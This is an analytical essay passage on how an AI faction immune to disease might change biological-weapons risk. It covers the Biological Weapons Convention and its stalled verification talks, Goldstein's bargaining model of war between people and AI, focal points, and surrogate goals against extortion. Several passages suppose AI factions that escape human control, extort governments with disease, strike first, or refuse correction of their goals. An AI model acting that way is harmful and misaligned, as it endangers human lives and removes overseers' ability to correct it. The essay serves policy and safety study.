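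Norway did better still, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine, who cite this research, doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

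History gives some support to the idea that rulers treat people better when they need them to fight. *The Intelligence Curse* repeats the argument that bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could have good weapons and dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and economic inequality then fell. Armies of drones could reverse this change.

If the argument is right, governments would find it easy to neglect protection against disease. Respirators and clean air keep workers productive, but protecting people who do not work brings in no revenue. Competition with another machine-based power would make this worse, because money spent on ventilation is not available for drones. Officials could let a stockpile expire, or postpone replacing the filters for another year, without any minister having to decide to abandon anyone.

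But governments already protect many people whose work they do not need. Rich countries spend heavily on pensions and health care for retired people. In 2020 many governments shut down large parts of their economies to slow COVID-19, although most of the people it killed were old. Retired people vote, and so do adult children who want their parents to live. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can counteract economic incentives, but expect the incentives to outweigh them in the long run. How well a government protected its people would depend on whether their votes still counted once it could run its economy and army without them.

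Researchers also dispute the resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that oil and mineral wealth did not generally make countries less democratic over the long term. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong also rejected the standard account. Another argued that AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous, and that people should worry about losing control of it before worrying about unemployment. That may be the right order, but people ruled by an AI faction that did not need them would face the same problem.

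Even if automation made everyone so rich that protection cost almost nothing, that wealth would not get people protected unless somebody with power wanted it to. The United States could already easily afford reusable respirators for its vital workers, but it has not bought them. Greenblatt observes that organisations almost never do well at goals that are tiny, cheap and unlike the rest of their work.

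A government that cared less about its people would be harder to blackmail, so a rival would have less reason to threaten them with disease. But the people would be more exposed to natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and any power that wanted their land.

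## What could keep such a conflict from being fought at the expense of living things?

Almost every state has promised not to have biological weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had 189 parties in September 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). The convention would still bind a government that no longer needed its people. But the diplomats who negotiated it had human governments in mind, and nobody inspects its parties to check that they comply.

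### What the treaties ban

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment designed to deliver such agents as weapons. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but not to make a weapon. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers agents that do not exist yet, such as mirror bacteria, if anyone made them as a weapon. The ban is not limited to particular targets, so it presumably also covers microbes meant to damage machines. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that efforts to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and military equipment.

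The main ban in the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol had already prohibited in war. In 1996 the parties agreed that the Convention effectively bans use as well.

The Convention applies to companies and individuals through national law. Each party must prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. In the United States, a person who breaks the resulting criminal law can go to prison for life. In 2004 the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 required every country to pass laws against biological weapons in private hands, whether or not it had joined the Convention. A company or a small elite with robots would therefore be subject to the laws of the state where it operated, for as long as that state could enforce them.

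An AI faction acting for itself fits badly into this system. Resolution 1540 applies to any "individual or entity" acting without a state's lawful authority, which could include an AI faction, but governments have the duty to stop it. Prosecutors could charge the people who helped the faction but not the AI itself, since criminal law applies to people and organisations. Only states can join the Convention, so the faction could join only if it formed a state that other states recognised.

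The 1976 convention on environmental modification might cover diseases of forests and wildlife. It bans the hostile use of techniques that change the Earth, including its living things, by deliberately manipulating natural processes, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Its negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean a period of months, or about a season. They listed upsetting a region's ecological balance as one possible effect. The ban would probably cover a fungus released to destroy an enemy's forests. But the treaty only prohibits harming other members, and fewer than 80 states have joined. It also bans use but not possession, so preparing the fungus would not violate it, though it would violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

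### The talks on verification

In 1994 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group to draft legally binding measures, possibly including verification, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2023), the treaty's secretariat. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Verification returned to the formal agenda only when the parties created a new working group in 2022. A year later many governments were still in the "early stages of conceptual thinking" about it, according to UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute.

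The group held its second-last session in August 2026. By the end, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie. The talks are further from success than this makes them sound, because every agreement is provisional until all the delegations accept the whole text, and any one of them can block it. In August some delegations objected in public to wording they had accepted in private.

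If delegates adopt the report, it would set up another working group to discuss compliance and verification, but it would not create any inspections. Delegates have settled most of what the new group could discuss, but were still disputing whether it could lead to anything legally binding. The current group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates already wonder privately whether a different forum might work better, and Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice.

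Disputes over transfers of biological materials and technology are another obstacle, besides verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that states remain deeply divided over them. Some want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme.

Russia says it wants a binding protocol with effective verification, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov repeated this in September, according to Interfax. The Soviet Union's secret programme makes other states wary of such promises. In October, Russia, China and 16 other countries asked the UN to review its procedures for investigating alleged biological and chemical attacks, which have not changed since 1990, according to the Russian state media report *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe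 Mechanism* (Sputnik, 2026). A review could modernise the procedures, or give states that fear an investigation a chance to weaken them.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urges supporters of the treaty to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The proposal had few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* reports finding no official text of the prepared speech, and suspects that some of the speech's policy comments lacked the backing of other government departments. Eleven months after the speech, the American delegation in Geneva raised questions about the words "legally binding".

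*How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, an article from Georgetown University, sensibly argues that AI cannot create a verification system that states have not agreed to, but could help them collect, compare and interpret information. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement to control the use of AI in making biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

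### What could inspectors check?

According to CBW Events, the diplomats who led the 2023 discussion of verification wanted any arrangement to be politically palatable, technologically feasible and financially viable. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but this kind of accounting is harder with pathogens because they multiply. Inspections are also difficult because a laboratory that studies vaccines can look much like one that works on weapons.

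Inspectors can still find a large programme. In the 1990s UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of material for growing microbes, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. AI would probably be most useful for the laborious work of comparing trade records with scientific papers, satellite images and a country's own declarations.

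An AI tool that looked for illegal biological facilities would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of the world's 10,000 facilities were illegal, and the tool flagged 90% of the illegal ones and 1% of the others. It would flag 9 illegal facilities and about 100 legal ones, so roughly 11 out of 12 flags would be wrong. Inspectors would have to visit the flagged sites, which the Convention gives them no right to do.

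Governments could also require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders, and could inspect the records. This would help most against small groups, which have to buy the DNA they cannot make themselves. It would reveal much less about a state or a self-sufficient AI faction that bought nothing from these companies.

Defectors have been one of the best sources of information about secret programmes, and automated laboratories are unlikely to produce any. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Inspectors of an automated laboratory could ask for sealed sensors and continuous records from the machines. They could also test a copy of the AI that ran the laboratory, which they could never do with a human scientist. But they would have to know that the copy was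 genuine and that they had found every laboratory. Researchers also cannot yet examine an AI system and reliably tell what it intends.

Monitoring thorough enough to find every small laboratory could itself be dangerous. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a possible future in which surveillance that people need for protection against rogue actors gradually expands into totalitarian control.

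### Why would an immune power keep a ban?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model of war to AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and have conflicting goals. Two sides, A and B, compete for resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes whatever remains after the war destroys a share *d*. Fighting is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. If the sides are evenly matched and a war would destroy 20%, each expects 0.4 from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gave each more than 0.4.

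Goldstein uses the same *d* for both sides, but disease would destroy much more of what people value than of what an indifferent AI values. Suppose a war with even odds would destroy half of what people stood to win but only 5% of what the AI stood to win. People would then expect 0.25 from fighting and the AI 0.475. Both sides could still gain from a peaceful deal, but people would accept as little as a quarter of the resources to avoid war. In this model, immunity to disease strengthens the AI's bargaining position without making war more likely.

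War can still happen if the two sides disagree about who would win, or if they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein expects both problems to be worse than usual between people and AI. People struggle to measure what AI systems can do, and neither side would have a previous war to learn from. People might also expect the AI to grow stronger and demand better terms later, which would give them a reason to attack while they could still win. The AI might expect this and strike first.

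A growing AI faction might also lose its reasons to keep a ban on biological weapons. Suppose a faction expects its trade with people to be worth 3 units a year for ten more years. It could gain 25 units by releasing a disease, but this would end the trade. It would keep the ban, because it would lose 30 units by breaking it. If its robots learned to make most of what it bought, and the trade became worth only 1 unit a year, it would lose only 10 units, so it would gain more than it lost by releasing the disease.

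Some other bargains would be even harder to make than a ban on biological weapons. Goldstein notes that an AI that accepted an off switch, or a limit on improving itself, would be weaker in every later negotiation. A power that destroyed its pathogens would keep its computers and knowledge, so it could start again if the deal collapsed. That makes the ban easier to accept but less valuable to everyone else.

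### Could "no biological weapons" be a shared limit?

Two enemies can both prefer a limited war to a total one and still fail to limit it, because neither knows where the other will stop. Schelling argued that they often settle on a focal point, an obvious stopping place that each expects the other to recognise. A coastline can be a focal point, as can the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons.

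Goldstein uses a game to illustrate the problem. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does better by limiting the war if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A focal point can raise each side's confidence above that level.

"No biological weapons" has some of the qualities of a good focal point. The line between no disease and some disease is easier to recognise than a line between a little and a lot, and a century of law supports it. But Schelling also thought it mattered whether the other side could respond in kind if someone crossed the line. People could not do that against an enemy that cannot fall ill. For this reason, Goldstein thinks the usual distinctions between types of weapon may mean little in a war with AI.

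The AI's immunity to disease could also change the payoffs. If a disease raised the AI's payoff for breaking a mutual limit from 0.3 to 0.5, the AI would do better to break the limit even if it were certain that people would hold back. A focal point would not help then, because it only helps sides that want to stop in the same place.

A better focal point might pair disease with something that threatens machines. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal for "price lists", which here would match each human city with a particular group of computers. The AI would know in advance which computers it would lose if a disease struck a city. A more natural pairing might be a ban on all weapons that copy themselves, both pathogens and self-spreading computer viruses. Each side would give up a weapon that could devastate the other. But computer viruses are already common, so the limit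 would be unclear from the start.

Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, or partly biological bodies. A border is a familiar focal point, and an AI with its own territory would have its data centres away from human cities, so people could attack them without killing one another. But the AI would also have more reason to build an economy that did not need people. Partly biological bodies would restore some shared vulnerability, unless the AI could protect them or replace them with metal ones.

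Goldstein assumes the two sides are roughly equal. He accepts that his analysis would not apply to an AI vastly more powerful than people, just as people do not bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill.

### Surrogate goals

A shared limit might prevent attacks but still leave people exposed to threats. Surrogate goals, which the researcher Tobias Baumann proposed in 2018, would make those threats less harmful by redirecting them from people to something unimportant.

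Suppose a government makes 10 million numbered metal discs, one for each citizen an AI faction could kill, and commits to treating the destruction of a disc as it would treat a death. The faction wants chips worth 10 and threatens to release a disease unless it gets them. If it released the disease, the government would lose 100 and the faction would lose 5 through retaliation. The government gives in to 90% of such threats, and the faction carries out its threat whenever the government refuses.

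| What the faction threatens | If the government gives in (90%) | If it refuses (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Government −10, faction +10 | Government −100, faction −5 | Government −19, faction +8.5 |
| Discs | Government −10, faction +10 | Government 0, faction −5 | Government −9, faction +8.5 |

The faction does equally well either way, and the government does better by 10. Expected deaths fall from a million to none. The discs prevent the deaths when extortion goes wrong, but they don't prevent extortion itself, because the government still loses its chips when it gives in.

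Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the mathematics behind this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). They ask when players can change a game so that nobody ends up worse off than in the original, whatever the players would have done in it. The example satisfies this condition because the discs would save lives without making the faction worse off, even if the government refused half of all threats or nearly all of them. Even a government that intended never to give in might want the discs, in case an extortionist carried out its threat anyway.

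The main condition is that both sides treat the discs exactly as they would have treated people. If the faction suspected that the government would never hand over chips to save metal, it would threaten people as before. The government would be tempted to refuse, because it would lose nothing by refusing that time. The government would also have to punish the destruction of discs as if people had died. If it did not, and the faction lost 1 instead of 5 by destroying them, the faction's average gain would rise from 8.5 to 8.9, making threats slightly more attractive.

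Voters might not support a government that gave up a data centre to save a box of discs, and a new government could abandon the policy. An AI negotiator might be more credible because its designers could build in the commitment and perhaps let others check it.

Another objection is that the discs could attract new extortionists. A criminal gang or a hostile state that would never threaten to kill millions of people might readily threaten some discs. The government could ignore anyone who could not attack people, but then an extortionist would need a real biological weapon to be taken seriously, and that weapon could still leak. Surrogate goals also don't protect people from a power that wants them dead, for example because it wants their land.

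### Comparing the remedies

Different remedies would work against different powers. The table uses the four combinations of need and concern, and its entries are conjecture. The columns describe the possible attacker, except in the row on surrogate goals, where they describe the victim of a threat.

| Remedy | Needs and values people | Values people but does not need them | Needs people but does not value them | Neither needs nor values people |
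|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with verification | Helps | Helps | Helps while it wants good relations with other powers | Helps only if others can reward or punish it |
| Limit that pairs disease with attacks on machines | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps if people can still damage its machines |
| Surrogate goals | Protect its people from threats | Protect its people from threats | Little use | Little use |
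| Physical protection | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Keeping people necessary | Preserves its need for people | Restores its need for people | Preserves its need for people | Gives it a need for people |
| Building in concern | Preserves its concern | Preserves its concern | Gives it concern | Gives it concern |

Physical protection is the only remedy that helps against all four without the attacker's cooperation, although it would do little for forests. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds a national strategy around such protection, combined with prevention and attribution. International cooperation is slower. Members of the World Health Organization have still not finished an annex to their pandemic agreement that would give countries fair access to vaccines in return for sharing pathogens quickly. They aim to finish it by May 2027 (WHO,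 *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

Governments could also try to keep people necessary to critical systems, for example by requiring human crews in power stations. The crews would have to do something the machines could not. If the law only required a person to press a button, an AI faction that had stopped obeying the law could build a robot to press it. Relying on people for work that machines could otherwise do would make the economy less efficient, so a country that did so could fall behind one that did not. And, as with the coerced workers discussed earlier, a power might protect only the people it needed.

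Recent diplomacy suggests that such limits would be hard to agree on. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a plan to work on a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. "Diplomats are very slow", said Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also chairs the working group on biological weapons.

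Building concern for living things into AI systems would do more than any treaty if it worked, because the AI would hold back even when nobody could detect or punish an attack. It could also protect wild animals and forests. But developers can't write goals directly into an AI system. Goldstein points out that systems learn them indirectly through training and may pursue something different when their circumstances change. An AI faction that had already escaped human control would be unlikely to let people correct its goals. The concern would also have to extend to everyone, since an AI that cared only about its owners could still serve a ruthless elite.

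An AI that cared about people would be easier to blackmail, as Elara-3 was in the AI Futures Project's scenario, so it might be a good candidate for a surrogate goal. Its developers could try to make it care about people and also respond to threats against the discs as it would to threats against people. They would have to be very careful that it never sacrificed people to save the discs.
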